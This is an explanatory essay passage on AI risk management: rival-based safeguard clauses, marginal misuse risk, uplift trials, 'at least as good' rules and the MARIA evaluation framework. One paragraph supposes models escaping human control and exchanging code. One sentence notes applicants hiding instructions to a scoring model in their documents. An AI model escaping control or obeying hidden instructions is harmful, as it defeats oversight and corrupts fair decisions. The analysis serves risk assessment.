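Even a company's own model can be hard to classify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic knows much less about other companies' models, because public reports may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Other companies' safeguards are even harder to judge, since developers keep some of them confidential and a model's answers don't reveal them all. A company that wants to relax its own safeguards also has a motive to overestimate its rivals' capabilities and underestimate their precautions.

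Even if the company gets all this right, the total risk of misuse will stay the same only if further conditions hold. Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

For example, if 100 people want help with an attack and only 30 of them know about the rival's unprotected model and can run it, 30 get help. If the better-known company also drops its safeguards, all 100 get help. The additional 70 people make its marginal risk more than twice the risk the rival created, although the two models are equally capable and equally unprotected. If all 100 could already use the rival's model, the marginal risk would be zero, unless the two models were more useful together than either is alone.

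The argument mostly fails for accidents. Williams and colleagues cite harms such as bad health advice and help with suicide attempts, which become more frequent as more people use a poorly protected model. If the rival has 10 million users and the company has 100 million, adopting the rival's standards raises the number of exposed people from 10 million to 110 million, even though a worse product was already on the market.

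The argument is also weak for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. Similar models may share a flaw, so a second one might add less risk. But escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

OpenAI's clause includes some protection against abuse. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but it still ties the standard to the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 10 on some scale and a rival released a model at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3.

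Koessler and colleagues also worry that if companies count the risk from models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The argument is most convincing for misuse of a model when a rival's equally capable model is already free to download, well known and easy to run. The company can then test the rival's model itself, and attackers have little reason to prefer either model. Most of the clauses apply much more broadly.

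Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes have killed more people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe more generally in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that new AI safety practices often depart from established risk management, or may even undermine it.

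### Uplift trials

Experimenters can measure one part of marginal risk directly with an *uplift trial*. They randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI system, then estimate the uplift from the difference between the groups' success rates. Raman and colleagues write that studies of weapons and hacking typically compare a model with what people can find through internet searches. They suggest that comparing the model with other available models could be more informative when assessing its release.

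In a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of the 77 who had AI models from mid-2025, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet.

The AI group did slightly worse, but nine successes in all are too few to distinguish a small loss from a substantial gain. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. A trial of this size might well have missed a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13%. Narrowing the interval to about 2 points either way would have required roughly 1,100 people in each group. The result also applies only to the models used in the trial, and later ones are considerably stronger.

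As with test scores, readers can't tell from the difference alone how high the rates are. If the rates had been 90.0% and 91.4%, AI would have been no more useful, but almost any novice could have completed the sequence with a search engine. In Hong and colleagues' study, more than nine in ten novices could not complete it, whichever tools they had.

The levels also affect how much uplift a trial can detect. If 95% of people succeed with the internet alone, no AI system can add more than 5 percentage points. If a task is so hard that nobody succeeds in either group, the difference is zero, but AI may still have brought people much closer to success. Reporting how many people completed each step would help show this.

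Estimating risk from uplift requires the success rates with and without AI, not just the difference between them. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt something that 5% of them can do without AI, and a model raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. The number who succeed rises from 50 to 70. A regulator who knows only the number of attempts and the 2-point increase can calculate the 20 extra successes, but not whether 50 or 500 people would have succeeded without AI.

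### Rules that require "at least as good"

Regulators sometimes define acceptable risk by comparison with existing systems. In European transport, the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires that a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". "Globally" refers to overall risk, so a new metro line may be somewhat worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

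Under GAMAB, the regulator doesn't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable. The comparator also differs from the one in the AI companies' clauses. A railway has to match the existing state of the art, so its requirement gets stricter as the state of the art improves, whereas a company that compares itself with its least careful rival has a looser requirement if that rival gets worse.

Even a rule like GAMAB limits only the risk of each system. If a country doubles its number of metro lines and the new lines are as safe as the old ones, it will have about twice as many accidents.

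The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let a company compare its model with competitors' open models when deciding how well to secure it. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code allows such comparisons for other risks.

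The word "similarly" needs care, as experience in medicine shows. When a new drug has some other advantage over the current one, such as fewer side effects, researchers use a *non-inferiority trial* to show that it isn't much less effective. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so the researchers set a margin in advance, and the new drug passes if it is worse by less than that margin.

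Suppose the current drug cures 90% of patients and the margin is 5 points. A new drug that cures 88% will pass if the trial is large enough, and it may then become the standard for the next trial. If each new drug is 2 points worse than the last, the fifth will cure only 80%. Every trial was sound, but the fifth drug would have failed against the original because it is 10 points worse. Statisticians call this *biocreep*, and the obvious remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the original one.

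An AI regulator could do the same by requiring each new model to be "similarly safe" to a fixed reference, such as a model that passed a full assessment in 2026, so that the standard can't drift. If the reference is instead whatever the company released last, a small loss can be accepted with each release, as with the drugs.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A company that wants to replace a process with an AI system may not know how good the process is, because it lacks the right answers to check the results against. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why these answers may be missing. They may be unknowable, as when nobody can tell what a defendant would have done if a judge had granted bail. They may also take years to emerge, cost too much to collect, or be something the organisation would prefer not to record.

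The MARIA framework compares the new system with the old one without using right answers. Evaluators can look at three things:

- *Predictability*: how much the results change when the evaluator repeats a request or rewords it.
- *Capability*: benchmark scores, speed, and agreement with human reviewers.
- *Interaction dominance*: which system wins in structured games, such as trying to change the other's beliefs.

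The new system counts as better only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluator reports that the two are incomparable and says which further tests could settle the matter.

Chen and colleagues tried part of this on an organisation that scores written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third decides if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation was considering replacing one of the two scorers with a language model. Both people and the model scored consistently when they repeated the task, but at systematically different levels. The model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and it reacted slightly more to rewording than they did. The changed process also seemed to favour large vendors slightly, and applicants could hide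 instructions to the model in their documents.

The organisation could find these useful warnings without deciding which applications deserved to win, but they don't show whether the new process makes better decisions. A reviewer who gives every application a 3 is consistent, but the scores are useless for choosing between applications. Lower agreement with people could mean that the model is worse, or that it detects things people miss, like the AI system that found cancers the doctors couldn't see.

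The framework also assumes that the existing process carries a tolerable risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people often accept such processes because nothing has gone badly wrong or because there was no alternative, and that these processes can contain systematic biases that nobody has measured. If the two human reviewers share a prejudice, a model with the same prejudice will agree closely with them.

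Chen and colleagues suggest saving scarce expert checks for critical cases in which people and the AI system disagree. This can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the old and new processes each accept or reject the same 100 applications and disagree on 10. On the other 90, both processes are right or both are wrong. Those cases don't affect the difference in errors, so experts need to check only the 10 disputed ones. If they side with the new process on 6, it made 2 fewer mistakes than the old one.

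That result is exact for these applications, and it takes a tenth of the work of checking all of them. But it would be the same whether both processes were wrong about none of the other 90 or about 50 of them. The new process would make 4 mistakes and the old one 6 in the first case, and 54 and 56 in the second. If the organisation cares only about errors, it should switch either way, but it has to check some of the 90 to learn whether the new process is fit to decide who gets the money.
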